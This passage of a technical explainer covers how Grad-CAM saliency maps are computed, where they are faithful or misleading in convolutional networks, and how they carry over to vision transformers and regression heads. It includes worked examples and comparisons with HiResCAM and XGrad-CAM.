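# Grad-CAM beyond convolutional classifiers: vision transformers and regression networks

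## How Grad-CAM works on a convolutional classifier

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) draws a heatmap over an image to show which regions mattered to a neural network's output. The heatmap, also called a saliency map, is an array of scores, one per image region. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for convolutional neural networks, then the standard tool for recognising images, and tested it mostly on classifiers, which sort images into categories such as "tiger cat" or "boxer". It works on a trained network without retraining and needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. A table in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) lists 31,032 citations for the original paper.

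Many researchers now use Grad-CAM on networks other than convolutional classifiers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 175 papers that apply it, or a close relative, to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and have no convolutional feature maps. Of those papers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Researchers also apply Grad-CAM to regression networks, which output a quantity instead of a class. *Age Estimation of the Cervical Vertebrae Region Using Deep Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to map the parts of neck X-rays that mattered to a network's estimate of a person's age. The Alan Turing Institute's web page on the technique, *Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, still lists as a limitation that it suits only convolutional networks, although the page links to a software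 package that supports vision transformers.

What a Grad-CAM heatmap shows for a transformer or a regression network depends on what the calculation does in its original setting, a convolutional classifier. That calculation is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Feature maps, logits and gradients

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter responds to one kind of pattern and produces a grid of responses, called a feature map or channel. According to *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025), high values in the grid suggest that a feature is present, and low values suggest that it is absent. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, while later layers respond to object parts and produce coarser grids. In VGG, a classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues used heavily, the last convolutional layer produces 14 × 14 maps.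 Feature maps keep the spatial layout of the image, so the top-left cell of a late map still corresponds roughly to the top-left of the image.

The rest of the network reduces these maps to one raw score per class, the logit. A final softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Grad-CAM starts from the logit. A class's probability can rise only because another class's logit fell, so the logit is a better quantity to explain.

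The gradient of a class's logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes as that activation increases. It is positive if a small increase in the activation would raise the logit and negative if it would lower it. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for every activation in a layer in one backward pass.

An older kind of saliency map takes the gradient all the way back to the pixels. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the results as noisy. Selvaraju and colleagues criticized pixel-level methods for producing nearly the same map whichever class was chosen. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" and "dog" maps from a popular refinement of pixel gradients looked almost identical. To get a class-specific map, the researchers stopped the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Features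 there are abstract enough to distinguish a cat from a dog, and they still have positions, which the later fully connected layers discard.

### The calculation

The user picks a class $c$ and a convolutional layer, runs the image through the network, and stores the layer's feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ along with the logit $y^c$. Backpropagation from that one logit then gives a gradient for each cell $(i,j)$ of each channel $k$. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the grid to get a single weight per channel:

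$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. Selvaraju and colleagues describe $\alpha_k^c$ as a partial linearisation of the network beyond the chosen layer, meaning that Grad-CAM replaces everything between the feature maps and the logit with one multiplier per channel.

Next it adds up the channels, each times its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

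$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to keep only the features that raise the chosen class's score, reasoning that negative values probably belong to other categories in the image. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately.

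Averaging the gradients removes all their spatial information, so they determine only how much weight each channel gets. The location of each channel's contribution to the map depends entirely on where that channel was active.

The result is as coarse as the feature maps. To lay it over the photograph, the software enlarges it, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly. Going from 14 × 14 cells to an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell has to cover a block 16 pixels wide, and the soft contours in a typical Grad-CAM picture are a product of the blending. Most implementations also rescale the values to run from 0 to 1:

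$$L^c_{\text{overlay}} = \frac{L^c - \min L^c}{\max L^c - \min L^c}$$

This rescaling makes the colours easy to see but discards the absolute size of the scores. The hottest cell gets a 1 whether its original score was large or barely above zero, so nobody can compare the strength of evidence in two images by how red they are. If the ReLU has zeroed the whole map, the formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

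### A network with two channels

Take a network whose last convolutional layer has just two channels, each a 2 × 2 grid. For some image the activations are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first channel has detected its pattern at the top left, and the second has detected a different pattern at the bottom right. The rest of the network averages each channel over its four cells, multiplies the two averages by 4 and −2, and adds the products to get the logit. The averages are 0.5 and 1, so the logit is 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = 0.

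Raising any one cell of $A^1$ by a small amount raises that channel's average by a quarter of the amount, and the logit by 4 times that. The gradient is therefore 1 in every cell of the first channel. By the same reasoning it is −0.5 in every cell of the second. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, and the channel weights are 1 and −0.5. The weighted sum is

$$1 \cdot A^1 - 0.5 \cdot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^c = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

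Before the ReLU, the scores in the signed map add up to the logit, a property called conservation. The top left contributes +2 and the bottom right −2, which gives the network's output of 0. The ReLU removes the −2, so the scores no longer add up to the output. An image with nothing at the bottom right would have the same heatmap but a logit of 2.

The heatmap depends on the class chosen. A second class might weight the same two averages by −1 and 3. Its channel weights are then −0.25 and 0.75, its signed map has −0.5 at the top left and +3 at the bottom right, and its heatmap highlights only the bottom right. The feature maps are the same as before, so the difference between the two heatmaps comes entirely from the gradients.

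Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed flipping the sign of the gradients before averaging, to show the regions with negative values that the ReLU otherwise sets to zero. For the first class, the weights become −1 and 0.5, which leaves a +2 at the bottom right, the region that counted against the class. They called the result a counterfactual explanation, since removing what is in that region should make the network more confident in the class.

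Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), works only on networks like this one, which end in average pooling followed by a linear layer. CAM combines the channels using the linear layer's weights, here 4 and −2. Grad-CAM's weights are the same numbers divided by the number of cells, and the rescaling step removes this difference. In this sense, Selvaraju and colleagues call their method a generalisation of CAM. Grad-CAM doesn't require those final layers because gradients exist for any differentiable network.

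### What the example takes for granted

The example's arithmetic came out neatly in part because each channel is a spatial map of one pattern. The top-left cell corresponds to the top left of the image, and a channel represents the same pattern in every cell, so it makes sense to give the whole channel a single weight. Wall and colleagues say the method requires both spatial maps and channels that each encode a meaningful visual pattern.

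The example also leaves out negative evidence on the assumption that the viewer doesn't need it, which is reasonable for a classifier. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the region that lowers the "cat" logit is quite likely the dog, and someone who asked about the cat may not need to see it. But a predicted age has no competing classes to which the negative evidence could belong, and a region that lowers the estimate from 70 to 60 explains the prediction as much as one that raises it.

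Finally, only an average and a linear layer separate the feature maps from the logit, so the gradient is the same in every cell and its mean is an exact summary. With more layers in between, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and the mean may then misrepresent how the network used the channel. Selvaraju and colleagues saw a related effect in a ResNet, a very deep convolutional network, where maps from earlier layers were markedly worse at distinguishing classes than maps from the last layers.

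### Inside a vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the vision transformer by applying a design from language processing to pieces of an image instead of words. The network first cuts the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 pixel image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector called the patch token, which has 768 entries in ViT-Base, the smallest model they describe. The network then adds to each token a position embedding, a learned vector that depends on the patch's place in the sequence.

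One more token, the CLS token (for "class"), goes at the front. It belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. It takes in information from the other tokens layer by layer, and the final classifier takes only the CLS token as input.

Tokens exchange information through attention. From each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, and a softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. The token then receives the sum of all the values in those proportions. Written for all tokens at once, with $q$, $k$ and $v$ holding the queries, keys and values and $D_h$ the length of a query, this is

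$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(qk^{\top}/\sqrt{D_h}\big), \qquad \text{output} = Av.$$

The table $A$ is the attention map. By convention it shares a letter with the feature maps above, but it has little in common with them. With 196 patches and a CLS token, it has 197 rows and 197 columns, and each row records how much one token draws on every other. Each layer computes several of these maps in parallel, one per attention head. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention maps for a single image.

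The layer adds the output of attention to the existing token through a residual connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the layer adds that result too. A patch token late in the network is thus the sum of what came from its own patch and what each layer has added, which may include information from the far side of the image.

Grad-CAM's two formulas run without an error on a vision transformer once a few lines of code arrange the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, the same size as VGG's last feature maps, and treat the 768 entries of each token as channels. But the tokens are less like feature maps than these dimensions suggest. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that convolutional networks have locality and two-dimensional neighbourhoods built into every layer, whereas attention is global from the start and a vision transformer has to learn nearly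 all spatial relations from data. The token at position 57 began as one particular patch, but how much of its content still concerns that patch ten layers later has to be tested empirically.

The route to the output also differs. In the two-channel network, every cell feeds the logit through the same average, whereas in a transformer with a CLS token, a patch influences the logit only through attention. Some vision transformers instead average their patch tokens and pass the result to a linear layer. The worked example applies to these almost unchanged, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows that plain CAM extends to them directly. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this design worked about as well as the CLS token once they had adjusted the learning rate. For the more common CLS design, someone has to choose which of the network's many internal vectors and tables to use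 as the feature map.

### Regression heads

A network's head is its last few layers, which turn its internal features into an output. A classification head has one output per class. A regression head outputs one or a few numbers, without a softmax.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, give a typical example. They froze several convolutional networks pretrained on general images and trained a small head on top of each, with two hidden layers followed by a linear layer with a single output. The output predicted how authentic people would find an AI-generated picture, on a scale from 0 to 100. To get a heatmap, they used this prediction in place of the class logit and ran the usual calculation on the last convolutional layer. The original Grad-CAM paper allows this, as Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that $y^c$ can be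 any differentiable activation. Unlike the original method, Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the sign of the map values, with red where a region raised the predicted rating and blue where it lowered it. The standard ReLU would have set the negative values to zero.

A convolutional network with a regression output still has the feature maps that Grad-CAM uses, but its heatmap should mean something different from a classifier's. A vision transformer lacks those feature maps, so one with a regression head has both problems.

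### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can be good in two senses, which the literature on Grad-CAM often confuses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call them plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for a heatmap means how well it matches what they expect the network to use. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the network did. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language models, but the distinction also applies to images. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the network must leave something out, so no method would meet a standard of perfect faithfulness.

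A saliency map can look wrong even when it faithfully shows what a network uses. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. As in the data used for several published systems, the positive images came from one source and the negative images from another. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also frequently marked the edges of the image and the laterality markers, which are small labels that show the left or right side of the body. Radiologists don't diagnose COVID-19 from these features, so a reader who judged the maps by plausibility might have concluded that the saliency method was broken.

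DeGrave and colleagues checked by editing the X-rays. When they pasted in a marker of the style more common among the positive images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Marker style differed between the two sources, which made it a confounder, a feature that goes along with the disease in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. The networks had learned to use this feature, so the odd-looking maps were accurate.

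Grad-CAM has produced maps of this kind too. In *Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology*, researchers deliberately printed the correct label, as a digit, onto the training images of tissue. The Grad-CAM heatmaps then highlighted the digit and not the tissue. When the researchers printed a false "0" for "no tumour" on an image of a tumour, the network misclassified it, as one would expect from the heatmaps.

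In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps concentrated on faces and hairstyles. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This supports the idea that the network had used gender as a shortcut, though less directly than editing the images would have.

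The opposite failure is harder to spot because the heatmap looks plausible. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review of medical uses, warns that a Grad-CAM heatmap can highlight anatomically sensible regions and still misrepresent how the network reached its prediction. Even a heatmap that highlights the right region doesn't show which feature the network used there. *Mask of Truth*, a study of shortcuts in medical images, raises this problem for photographs of the eye, where a network that detects glaucoma may use the correct region but not the correct feature.

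The early evidence for Grad-CAM was mostly about plausibility. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a localisation error of 56.5% against human-drawn boxes, compared with 61.1% for pixel gradients. They also showed 54 crowd workers sharpened Grad-CAM maps from two classifiers that had made the same correct predictions, and the workers tended to rate the more accurate classifier as more reliable. To test faithfulness, the researchers masked patches of the image and compared the resulting changes in class score with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254, which was higher than for the existing methods they tested but still weak.

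Even a faithful map describes only the network's behaviour, so if the network relies on a confounder, the map will highlight the confounder. *Deep Learning–Based Structural Brain Age Estimation in Bipolar Disorder and Schizophrenia*, which applies Grad-CAM to a network that estimates age from brain scans, cautions that the maps reflect the model's sensitivity to its input and that readers should not take the highlighted regions for biological causes of ageing.

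Human judgement cannot settle whether a map is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, add that without independent knowledge of what a network used, nobody can tell a wrong map from an accurate map of a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues obtained that knowledge by altering the image and observing how the output changed. Siegel and colleagues built prediction tasks in which they knew beforehand which part of the brain carried the signal.

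## When averaged gradients give the right map and when they do not

A Grad-CAM heatmap of a convolutional classifier can be an exact or misleading breakdown of the class score, depending on which layers follow the feature maps. It is exact, before Grad-CAM applies its ReLU, when the last convolutional layer feeds average pooling and then a single linear layer. Draelos and Carin (2020) note in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way. VGG instead flattens its last feature maps into one vector and passes it to three dense layers, the first of which has a separate weight for every position in every channel.

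### Average pooling and a linear layer

Let $w_k^c$ be the linear layer's weight for channel $k$ and class $c$, and $b^c$ its bias. The logit is a weighted sum of the channel averages. Changing the order of the additions gives the same number as a sum over cells:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b^c + \sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracketed term is the contribution of cell $(i,j)$ to the logit and also the value of Grad-CAM's map at that cell before the ReLU. As in the two-channel example, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, here $w_k^c/Z$, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The signed map therefore splits the logit exactly among the cells, except for the bias, which has no location in the image.

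Selvaraju and colleagues prove in their appendix that this is the older class activation map, apart from the factor $1/Z$. This equivalence is the strongest theoretical support for Grad-CAM, but it holds only for the layer directly before the pooling.

Averaging the gradients remains harmless when extra dense layers follow the pooling. Those layers receive only each channel's average, so a small change to a channel has the same effect in any cell, and the gradients stay uniform. For example, in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) turned malware files into images and trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to sort them into 17 families, using average pooling and two dense layers. Grad-CAM's maps were nearly identical to those of HiResCAM, a variant that skips the averaging. Bhavikatti and Stamp attributed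 the match to the coarse 7 × 7 grid, but the pooling is enough to explain it at any resolution.

### A separate weight for each position

Without the pooling, a linear layer can weight the same pattern differently depending on where it is. For example, a patch of blue might count towards "boat" at the bottom of a photograph and against it at the top.

The smallest example has one channel with two cells. The activations are (2, 1), the linear layer's weights are (−1, 3), and there is no bias, so the class score is −1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 1. The first cell contributes −2 and the second +3. The gradients equal the weights, and Grad-CAM averages them to get a channel weight of 1, which gives a map of (2, 1). The usual rescaling to between 0 and 1 turns this into (1, 0), so the overlay highlights only the first cell, even though that cell lowered the class score.

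With a single channel, no weight could fix this, because multiplying a feature map by one number can scale it or flip its sign but cannot change the relative sizes of its cells. In a real network with hundreds of channels, the errors can partly cancel or add up.

The original tests of Grad-CAM were unlikely to expose the problem because they mostly measured localisation. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the average gradient with the maximum, the localisation error rose only from 59.65% to 59.96%. Taking the absolute value of every gradient reduced the error to 58.19%, even though this discards whether a feature raises or lowers the score. They noticed that those maps looked slightly worse, and that most of the test images contained only one class. Localisation error is a poor guide to faithfulness if it can improve when the sign of the gradient is discarded.

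### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin's remedy is to multiply each activation by its own gradient and then add up the channels:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. In the two-cell example, the result is (−2, 3), which matches the true contributions. The same holds for larger networks if a single linear layer follows the flattened feature maps. The gradient of the logit is then that layer's weights, and the layer computes the logit by summing weight times activation. After a ReLU, the map highlights exactly the cells that raised the score.

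The guarantee applies only when the network ends in exactly one fully connected layer, with or without average pooling before it, and the user computes the map at the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin do not extend it to other convolutional networks, such as VGG.

| Layers after the last feature maps | Grad-CAM before the ReLU | HiResCAM before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, one linear layer (ResNet) | Splits the logit exactly, apart from the bias | Same map |
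| Average pooling, several dense layers | No guarantee | Same map |
| Flattening, one linear layer | Can highlight cells that lowered the score or had no effect | Splits the logit exactly, apart from the bias |
| Flattening, several dense layers (VGG) | Can highlight cells that had no effect | No guarantee |

The guarantee no longer holds with a hidden layer, because the effect of one cell can then depend on another. Suppose a hidden unit subtracts the activation of cell B from that of cell A and applies a ReLU. If A is 1 and B is 2, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0. The gradient is then zero for both cells, so HiResCAM gives both a score of zero, even though removing B would raise the output to 1.

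Draelos and Carin measured the effect of averaging in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, which they modified to end in one fully connected layer without average pooling. They tested both networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects in 20 classes. The mean distance between Grad-CAM's maps and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was zero, but this follows from the proof and isn't separate evidence.

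People nevertheless tended to find Grad-CAM's less faithful maps more convincing. Crowd workers compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on 250 image-class pairs, and for most classes they judged Grad-CAM's highlights larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers rated Grad-CAM's map as more focused and 13% HiResCAM's. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlined objects. Draelos and Carin conclude that Grad-CAM may be better for finding an object's outline, though not for explaining a network. Its spread was more worrying in chest CT scans, where it highlighted the heart and body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM applied to the same network highlighted the lungs.

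### XGrad-CAM

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, kept one weight per channel but changed how to compute it. They wanted the map to satisfy two axioms as closely as possible. One was conservation, and the other was sensitivity, which requires a channel's total in the map to equal the drop in score when that channel is set to zero. Their method, XGrad-CAM, averages the gradients with more weight on cells where the channel is more active:

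$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

On VGG-16, this reduced the average gap between the map's total and the class score from 30% of the score to 5%. The error in sensitivity fell from 0.313 to 0.085.

A map can add up to the correct score and still highlight the wrong cell. In the two-cell example, the channel weight is ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 3 = ⅓, which gives a map of (⅔, ⅓). The map sums to the correct score of 1, but the first cell still has twice the value of the second, so the rescaled overlay is the same as Grad-CAM's.

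### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, made the problem easy to check by building networks that provably ignore part of their input. Their theorem concerns a small, untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each block of cells) and a linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights to zero for the lower half of the grid and drew all the other weights at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position is at least

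$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2.$$

Here $V$ is the number of filters, $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the grid sizes before and after the max pooling, and $\lVert m\rVert_2$ measures the brightness of the image patch under the filter. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that has no effect on the output.

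The theorem concerns an expected value over random weights, so it doesn't imply that every such network produces a misleading map. Because the weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, the weighted sum of the channels at a given position is too. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves a positive average. The theorem also covers only networks before training.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed the last max pooling layer from VGG16 and trained the network on ImageNet. In the first dense layer, they permanently set to zero all weights from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the feature maps. Tracing the convolutions back to the image showed that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, could not affect the output. The network still classified well, with the right answer among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% without this restriction.

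Each test image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden part. They made 100 images by joining two photographs and another 100 with an image generator. They divided the heatmap's magnitude in the hidden strip (the square root of the sum of squared scores) by its magnitude in the whole image. The table shows the average ratios, multiplied by 100. A correct map would score 0, and a map with the same value everywhere would score about 49.

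| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The numbers show that Grad-CAM regularly highlighted an animal that could not affect the network's output, though they are not percentages of the heat. HiResCAM scored zero even though this network has several dense layers and falls outside its guarantee. A cell with no connection to the output has a gradient of zero regardless of the head's design, so the product of its gradient and activation is also zero.

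The result applies to heads like VGG's. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify the single linear layer in their theorem by calling it the dominant design since ResNet, but a ResNet pools each channel before its linear layer. Pooling gives every cell of a channel the same weight, so nobody could mask half the grid in this way, and Grad-CAM's map at the last layer would be exact.

### Noise and partial averaging

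Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, partly defends averaging. The paper treats the cells of the feature maps as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the network's output. A cell's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that cell joins the game, taken over every order in which the cells could join. If a linear approximation around the actual activations replaces the rest of the network, each cell's Shapley value equals its HiResCAM score. Grad-CAM loses this property but keeps more of the feature maps' content. Cai argues that this can be worthwhile because gradients in deep networks may be noisy or vanish, while activations preserve the image's layout more reliably.

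This defence holds only to the extent that the differences in gradient between cells are noise. In the masked VGG they were real, and averaging them away caused the error. A linear approximation is also less reliable for removing a whole region than for a small change, which is a reason not to treat HiResCAM's scores as exact outside its guarantee. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, is too broad in describing HiResCAM as restoring faithfulness, because it does not mention the condition on the head.

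*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. It arranges the gradients in a matrix with one row per cell and one column per channel. Grad-CAM in effect replaces every entry in a column with the column's mean, which assumes that the gradient has a flat spatial profile. SVD-Fusion CAM instead uses singular value decomposition to break the matrix into a sum of simpler patterns, each with one spatial profile and one set of channel weights. Keeping only the strongest pattern approximates the gradients at least as well as Grad-CAM does, and keeping all of them gives HiResCAM.

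The proof bounds the error for small changes in the activations. The experiments mostly test localisation. On brain scans with small tumours, the map's hottest point fell inside the tumour 71% more often than with HiResCAM, but the method also combines maps from several layers, so this improvement can't be attributed to the better weights alone.

### From cells to places in the image

The exact splits depend only on the network's head, not on convolution, so they hold for any set of vectors that a network averages or flattens before a linear layer. The output can also be a predicted number instead of a class score, which is why regression activation maps can use the same formula. Outside these conditions, HiResCAM isn't reliably better than Grad-CAM. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) found it less faithful than Grad-CAM in tests that removed image patches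 from a transformer's input.

Convolution connects each cell to a place in the image because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, but the connection is loose. In the masked VGG, HiResCAM left the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only the bottom 24% was hidden from the network. Pixels in the strip between could still affect the output, because the stacked convolutions carried their information up into cells that the dense layers used. HiResCAM correctly gave the masked cells a score of zero, but the enlarged overlay wrongly suggested that this strip, more than a third of the image, had no effect on the output.

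When a vision transformer averages its patch tokens before a linear layer, its output still splits exactly into one contribution per token. But global attention lets a token's content come from anywhere in the image, without even the loose limit that a receptive field sets in a convolutional network.

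## Computing Grad-CAM from transformer tokens

Each block of a vision transformer (one round of attention followed by a feed-forward network) computes several arrays that could take the place of the last convolutional layer's feature maps. Wall and colleagues list six candidates. The table gives their sizes for one 224 × 224 image in ViT-B/16, the version of ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches.

| Array | Contents | Size |
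|---|---|---|
| Normalised input | The tokens that enter the block, after layer normalisation | 197 × 768 |
| Attention map | How much each token draws on every other token | 197 × 197 per head |
| Head output | The mixture of values that each token receives | 197 × 64 per head |
| Normalised mid-block tokens | The tokens after attention and the first residual addition, normalised again | 197 × 768 |
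| Feed-forward output | What the feed-forward network adds to each token | 197 × 768 |
| Block output | The tokens that leave the block | 197 × 768 |

Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each token's entries so that all tokens have the same mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset to each dimension.

Five of the arrays have one row per token. The attention map has one entry per pair of tokens, so a heatmap made from it shows how information moved between tokens but not what they contained. Arrays of the same size also hold different information. For instance, the feed-forward output omits everything the token carried before that step, which can be most of the token. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the two branches that meet at each residual addition and found that patch tokens in the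 second half of the network came mainly through the residual connection.

The normalised input to a transformer block is free of information from other patches only in the first block. Tokens entering the twelfth block have been through eleven rounds of attention. Wall and colleagues nevertheless describe the normalised input as free of this information, because it comes before the block's own attention step.

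### From tokens to a heatmap

The token version of Grad-CAM can use any of the four arrays with 768 columns. The user runs the image through the network, stores the chosen array $F$, and backpropagates from the logit $y^c$ to get a gradient for every entry of $F$. The CLS token has no position in the image, so the software removes its row, leaving 196. It then treats the 768 embedding dimensions as channels and computes one weight for each.

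There are two common ways to compute the weights. One averages the gradients over the patch tokens, as the original method averages over cells. The other takes the gradient of the CLS token alone:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{ik}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{\mathrm{CLS},k}}$$

Either way, the score of patch $i$ is

$$L_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{768}\alpha_k F_{ik}\Big).$$

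The 196 scores are in the same order as the image patches, so the first 14 form the top row of a 14 × 14 grid, the next 14 form the second row, and so on. The grid is then enlarged and rescaled as it is for a convolutional network.

The CLS gradient gives the direction in which changing the CLS token would raise the class score fastest. Multiplying this gradient by a patch token gives a high score to any patch whose token points in that direction, whether or not the CLS token used information from that patch.

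The code in *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a tutorial for the widely used pytorch-grad-cam package, drops the first token, arranges the rest in a grid and moves the features to the dimension where the package reads channels. The grid in its ViT example is 12 × 12 because that model cuts a 384-pixel image into 32-pixel patches. For some models, the code must also remove other tokens that have no place in the image, such as DeiT's distillation token.

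### Why the last patch tokens have no gradient

In a convolutional network, the natural layer for Grad-CAM is the last one that still has spatial positions. Choosing the last such layer in a ViT with a CLS token gives a blank map.

To see why, take the last block and, for simplicity, a single attention head. Let $x_i$ be token $i$ as it enters the block, $z_i$ its normalised version, and $a_{ij}$ the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ compute the values and project the result back to 768 dimensions. After attention and the first residual addition, token $i$ is

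$$r_i = x_i + W_O\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_V z_j.$$

The feed-forward network then processes each token separately:

$$o_i = r_i + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(r_i)\big).$$

The classifier takes only $o_{\mathrm{CLS}}$, which depends on $r_{\mathrm{CLS}}$ and on no other token's $r_i$. Changing $r_i$ for a patch changes only $o_i$, which the network discards. So for every patch,

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial r_i} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial o_i} = 0.$$

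The gradients at the patch rows of the head output, the normalised mid-block tokens and the feed-forward output are also exactly zero, whatever the image. The channel weights are averages of these gradients, so they are all zero and the map is blank. Cheng and colleagues (2025), who propose an alternative called GradToken, describe the other tokens in the last layer as untrained because the gradients are zero during training too.

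The patches can still affect the output through the normalised input of the last block. The CLS token's update contains $a_{\mathrm{CLS},j}\,W_V z_j$ for every patch $j$, and the attention weights depend on the patches' keys, which the network also computes from $z_j$. The normalised input therefore has useful gradients, and it is the usual target for a ViT in pytorch-grad-cam. The tutorial's ViT example uses the output of the second-to-last block, which holds the same tokens just before normalisation. Its general advice is to pick the latest layer before the pooling or classifier, but following this literally on a ViT with a CLS token would give the blank map.

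Weighting the patch tokens by the CLS gradient avoids the blank map. But the 196 patch tokens in the last block's output have no effect on the prediction, so a heatmap computed there can't show how much each one contributed.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026) may have made this mistake in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They computed Grad-CAM for two ViTs at a layer they describe as the normalisation after the last block. However, the module name they give, "layernorm_after", suggests the normalisation between attention and the feed-forward network, where patch gradients are zero if the classifier takes only the CLS token. On pet photographs, 31% of the top-ranked pixels for ViT-B/16 fell inside the animal's outline. Random maps would have scored about the same, since the outlines covered 30% of the image on average. The score can't confirm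 that the layer was the cause, but a reader should rule out the choice of layer before blaming the network or Grad-CAM.

### What averaging discards

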